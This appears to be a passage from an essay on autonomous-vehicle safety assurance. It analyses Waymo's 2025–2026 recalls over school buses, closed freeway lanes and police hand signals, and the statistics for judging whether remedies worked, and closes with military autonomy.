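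Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep taxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. The software then sometimes calculated that a taxi waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the taxi on. Analysts use STPA to look for interactions like this one, where changing one part of the software made an older feature in another part dangerous.

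Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent software update outside the normal schedule, which was rolled out to every car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the defect.

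The last car was updated eight weeks after the first known case, which is fairly quick, but the defect doesn't account for every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, and the defect came from an August release, so it can't have caused the earliest. In Austin, the school district counted 20 citations by 1 December, at least eight more than Waymo attributed to the defect. Repairing only that defect would have left the other causes in place.

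The district had asked Waymo on 20 November to keep its taxis off the streets while children were boarding and leaving buses. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Four days later, Tanya Topka of NHTSA emailed the company to ask about this and whether it had a suitable software fix (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). The district's request was reasonable because it would have protected children while Waymo checked its repair, and Waymo would have lost only a few hours of service on school days.

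### What happened after the school-bus repair

School Bus Fleet quotes the district's complaint that five violations followed a reassuring letter from Waymo dated 5 November. Those cases are weak evidence against the repair, which did not reach every car until 17 November, and cases after that date are more informative.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children, then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers make this mistake too, but Waymo was supposed to have already fixed the problem in its taxis.

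The cause this time was a person's wrong answer, which the November update was not designed to prevent. An engineer could therefore truthfully say that the original defect was fixed, even though the dangerous behaviour had recurred. Owners should judge a repair by whether the behaviour stops, and use the causes to decide what to fix next. Here they might require a second check before a taxi passes anything that resembles a school bus.

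In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The Austin and Atlanta districts had reported 25 incidents by late November 2025, nearly all from before the remedy was complete, so the agency is presumably counting many later ones.

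Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Both statements can be true. If the later incidents mostly happened between November and March, the first repair was inadequate and something Waymo did afterwards worked better.

Austin had about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November, excluding the summer holidays. At the autumn 2025 rate, Waymo would have received about 27 citations in that time. It received none, which suggests, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate has fallen by almost 90 per cent. This assumes that the district still watches as closely and that the taxis still meet as many buses. A citation also requires somebody to record the violation and act on it, so Waymo could make a stronger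 case by publishing every pass that its own cars recorded, along with the number of buses they met.

The agency's comparison also fails to account for time and mileage. The defect was widespread for about two months, while the period after the repair lasted almost a year, and Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have followed the repair, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by 75 per cent. Incidents after the repair show that the behaviour continued, but a rate is needed to judge how much the repair helped.

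### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo engineering director had already mentioned construction and police activity as things that can differ on freeways. Roadworks were therefore a known situation under ISO 21448, and the task was to find out whether the cars handled them safely.

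The first half of the table below comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 2 July. The later incidents come from Waymo's November filing, as described in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
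|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Taxis in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks six times; Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
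| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo restricts operations to make such incidents less likely |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 10 and 11 November | Waymo adds further restrictions; California bans its driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles without a final remedy |

Waymo said the spring incidents happened because the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down if it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. Each change needed testing for new dangers. For example, a car that slows for roadworks that aren't there could cause a rear-end collision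 at freeway speed.

Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing the update, too soon to have much evidence from the field. Even a summer without incidents would have been weak evidence that the update worked. The 13 spring incidents fell on three days in the first six months or so of public freeway service, or about one day with incidents every nine weeks. At that rate, there was a one in five chance of having no incidents from 25 June to 1 October even if the update had no effect. To rule out the old rate with 95 per cent confidence, Waymo would have needed about 27 weeks without an incident. It could have gathered evidence faster by sending cars with safety drivers past many more closures.

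California's DMV issued its ban on 11 November, calling the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". It mentioned three taxis that entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to use their cars to block the San Francisco taxi, and that the DMV had gained the power to impose such targeted restrictions only in April. Waymo can still use other roads, and can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

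The DMV's freeway ban on Waymo has no end date. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as an expiring permit would. But the DMV hasn't publicly set a maximum failure rate or a number of closures the cars must get through, so the two sides could disagree about how much evidence is enough. Waymo went beyond the order by suspending freeway service in its other markets.

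### Did the restriction of 6 November work?

Eight incidents in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November is a rate of 0.22 a day. If the restriction had no effect, the expected number over the next three days would be

3 × 8/37 = 0.65.

If incidents are independent, the probability of three or more is

1 − e^(−0.65)(1 + 0.65 + 0.65²/2) = 0.03,

or about 3 per cent. Allowing for uncertainty in the earlier rate raises it to about 4 per cent. If the restriction had cut the rate by 90 per cent, three or more incidents would be a one in 23,000 event. On this reckoning the restriction almost certainly didn't achieve a reduction of that size, and the problem may even have been getting worse.

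But the incidents are very unlikely to be independent. Of the 13 in April and May, 12 happened on two days. Every taxi runs much the same software, so if one misreads an unusual row of cones, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. The number of taxis that enter a closure then depends mostly on how many reach it before somebody intervenes.

Counting closures would be better than counting cars. If the eight autumn incidents happened at four closures and the three on 9 November at one, an unchanged rate would give a 28 per cent chance of at least one such closure in three days, while a 90 per cent reduction would give a chance of about 3 per cent. This still suggests that the restriction did too little, but far less strongly than the count of cars does.

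The choice of dates weakens the test further. At the autumn rate, there's nearly an even chance that some three-day period within 40 days will contain three or more independent incidents, so an analyst who calculated a cluster's probability after noticing it would often get a result that looked significant. Here the restriction fixed the start of the period, which limits the problem, but the period ends on 9 November because the three incidents had happened by then. Waymo could have avoided this by deciding on 6 November how many closures to observe and how many entries would make it withdraw the cars.

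There is also some doubt about the dates. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that a DMV spokesman dated the Burlingame incident to 5 November. The three taxis involved may be among the eight earlier incidents, separate from the three on 9 November. If they are instead the 9 November three and the DMV's date is right, none of the 11 incidents followed the restriction, so they cannot be used to test it. Waymo's decision to add restrictions on 10 and 11 November fits the date in its own filing better, although the approaching ban could also explain it.

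Restrictions have failed elsewhere in Waymo's fleet. By 20 April 2026 the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps to keep taxis out of floodwater, as a stopgap until it had a full remedy. In May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because taxis were entering flooded streets. A restriction that depends on forecasts or knowing about every closure can fail when that information is wrong. Taking the cars off freeways altogether is cruder, but it works even when the company doesn't know about roadworks.

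### A stop signal that the software didn't retain

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, over how its taxis respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. An officer had signalled a taxi to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the taxi moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The software had recognised the signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe lost earlier information in a similar way.

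*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026) dates the collision to 8 May and the first updates to mid-September. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026). Repairing a known cause of a collision across the fleet therefore took six months. Waymo has identified only this one collision, which is too few to test whether the collision rate has changed. Engineers can still check the repair by hiding an officer from the car's view at hundreds of staged and simulated junctions, varying how long the view is blocked and what emerges afterwards.

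### When a near miss should count as a high-regret warning

Waymo reported no collision or injury in the 11 autumn incidents, and its two closed-lane recalls describe none in the 13 spring incidents. This is only partly reassuring. If the 24 incidents were independent trials, they would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a collision rate above about 12 per cent per incident. At the autumn pace, there would be about 100 incidents a year, so we can't rule out from this record alone a dozen collisions a year among construction workers and machinery. The number is probably much lower, because a car in a closed lane can still detect people and brake. But as with the road workers in the imaginary safety case, a car that has failed to detect the cones may be more likely than usual to miss the person behind them.

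How seriously to take a near miss depends on what prevented the harm. It is partly evidence that the design works if an independent safeguard stopped the car. But if the car was only lucky that the lane was empty, the owners should treat the event almost as seriously as an accident. The rider Elliot Slade described a near miss of this second kind in May, when his taxi sped up through a construction zone with police behind it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

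Engineers can measure how much luck mattered by replaying each near miss in simulation with people in different places. Suppose they replay the closed-lane incidents with workers standing wherever a road crew might stand, and the car hits someone in 2 per cent of runs. At 100 incidents a year, that predicts two collisions a year, which the owners can compare with their tolerable rate. If a hazard could kill several people, or every car in the fleet shares it, a single near miss with no safeguard between the machine and a person should be enough to restrict the system. For minor incidents, such as a scrape against an empty kerb, restrictions can wait until a pattern appears.

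By this test, both of Waymo's repeated failures were high-regret warnings. In one Austin case, a taxi stopped briefly for a bus and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo often responds to questions about these incidents by citing its low overall crash rates. Those rates are good evidence about ordinary driving, but a rare failure that nearly kills a child barely changes them.

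### Why military failures are harder to track

Outsiders know this much about Waymo because school buses carry cameras, passengers carry phones and US law makes companies file recall notices. Armed forces have good reason to keep their failures secret, since a navy that published how its crewless boats misidentify ships would teach an enemy how to deceive them. But secrecy can also hide a failure from other units, allies who use the same software, and the officials who approved the system.

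The data are also sparse. A weapon that fires 20 times a year would need 15 years without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, and by then engineers would have changed the software many times. In combat it may be impossible to tell what the weapon hit. A peacetime battery might not fire for years after its repair, whereas Waymo could watch for repeat failures within days of a restriction.

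Forces can get more evidence by recording what a weapon would have done if it had been able to fire. An air-defence battery that tracks 1,000 friendly and civilian aircraft a week with its launchers disabled gives testers 52,000 classifications a year to compare with the aircraft's true identities. If the battery mistakes one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, testers should find about five errors a year. Peacetime traffic lacks jamming and battle damage, so the wartime error rate could be much higher. Reviewers with security clearance could examine the details of each error and share the causes with every unit that runs the software.

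The Patriot crew in Kuwait in 2003 would probably have seen the Tornado reclassified if they had waited. They could have learned how often waiting was the right decision from a log of earlier tracks that were first displayed as missiles and then reclassified as aircraft a few seconds later.
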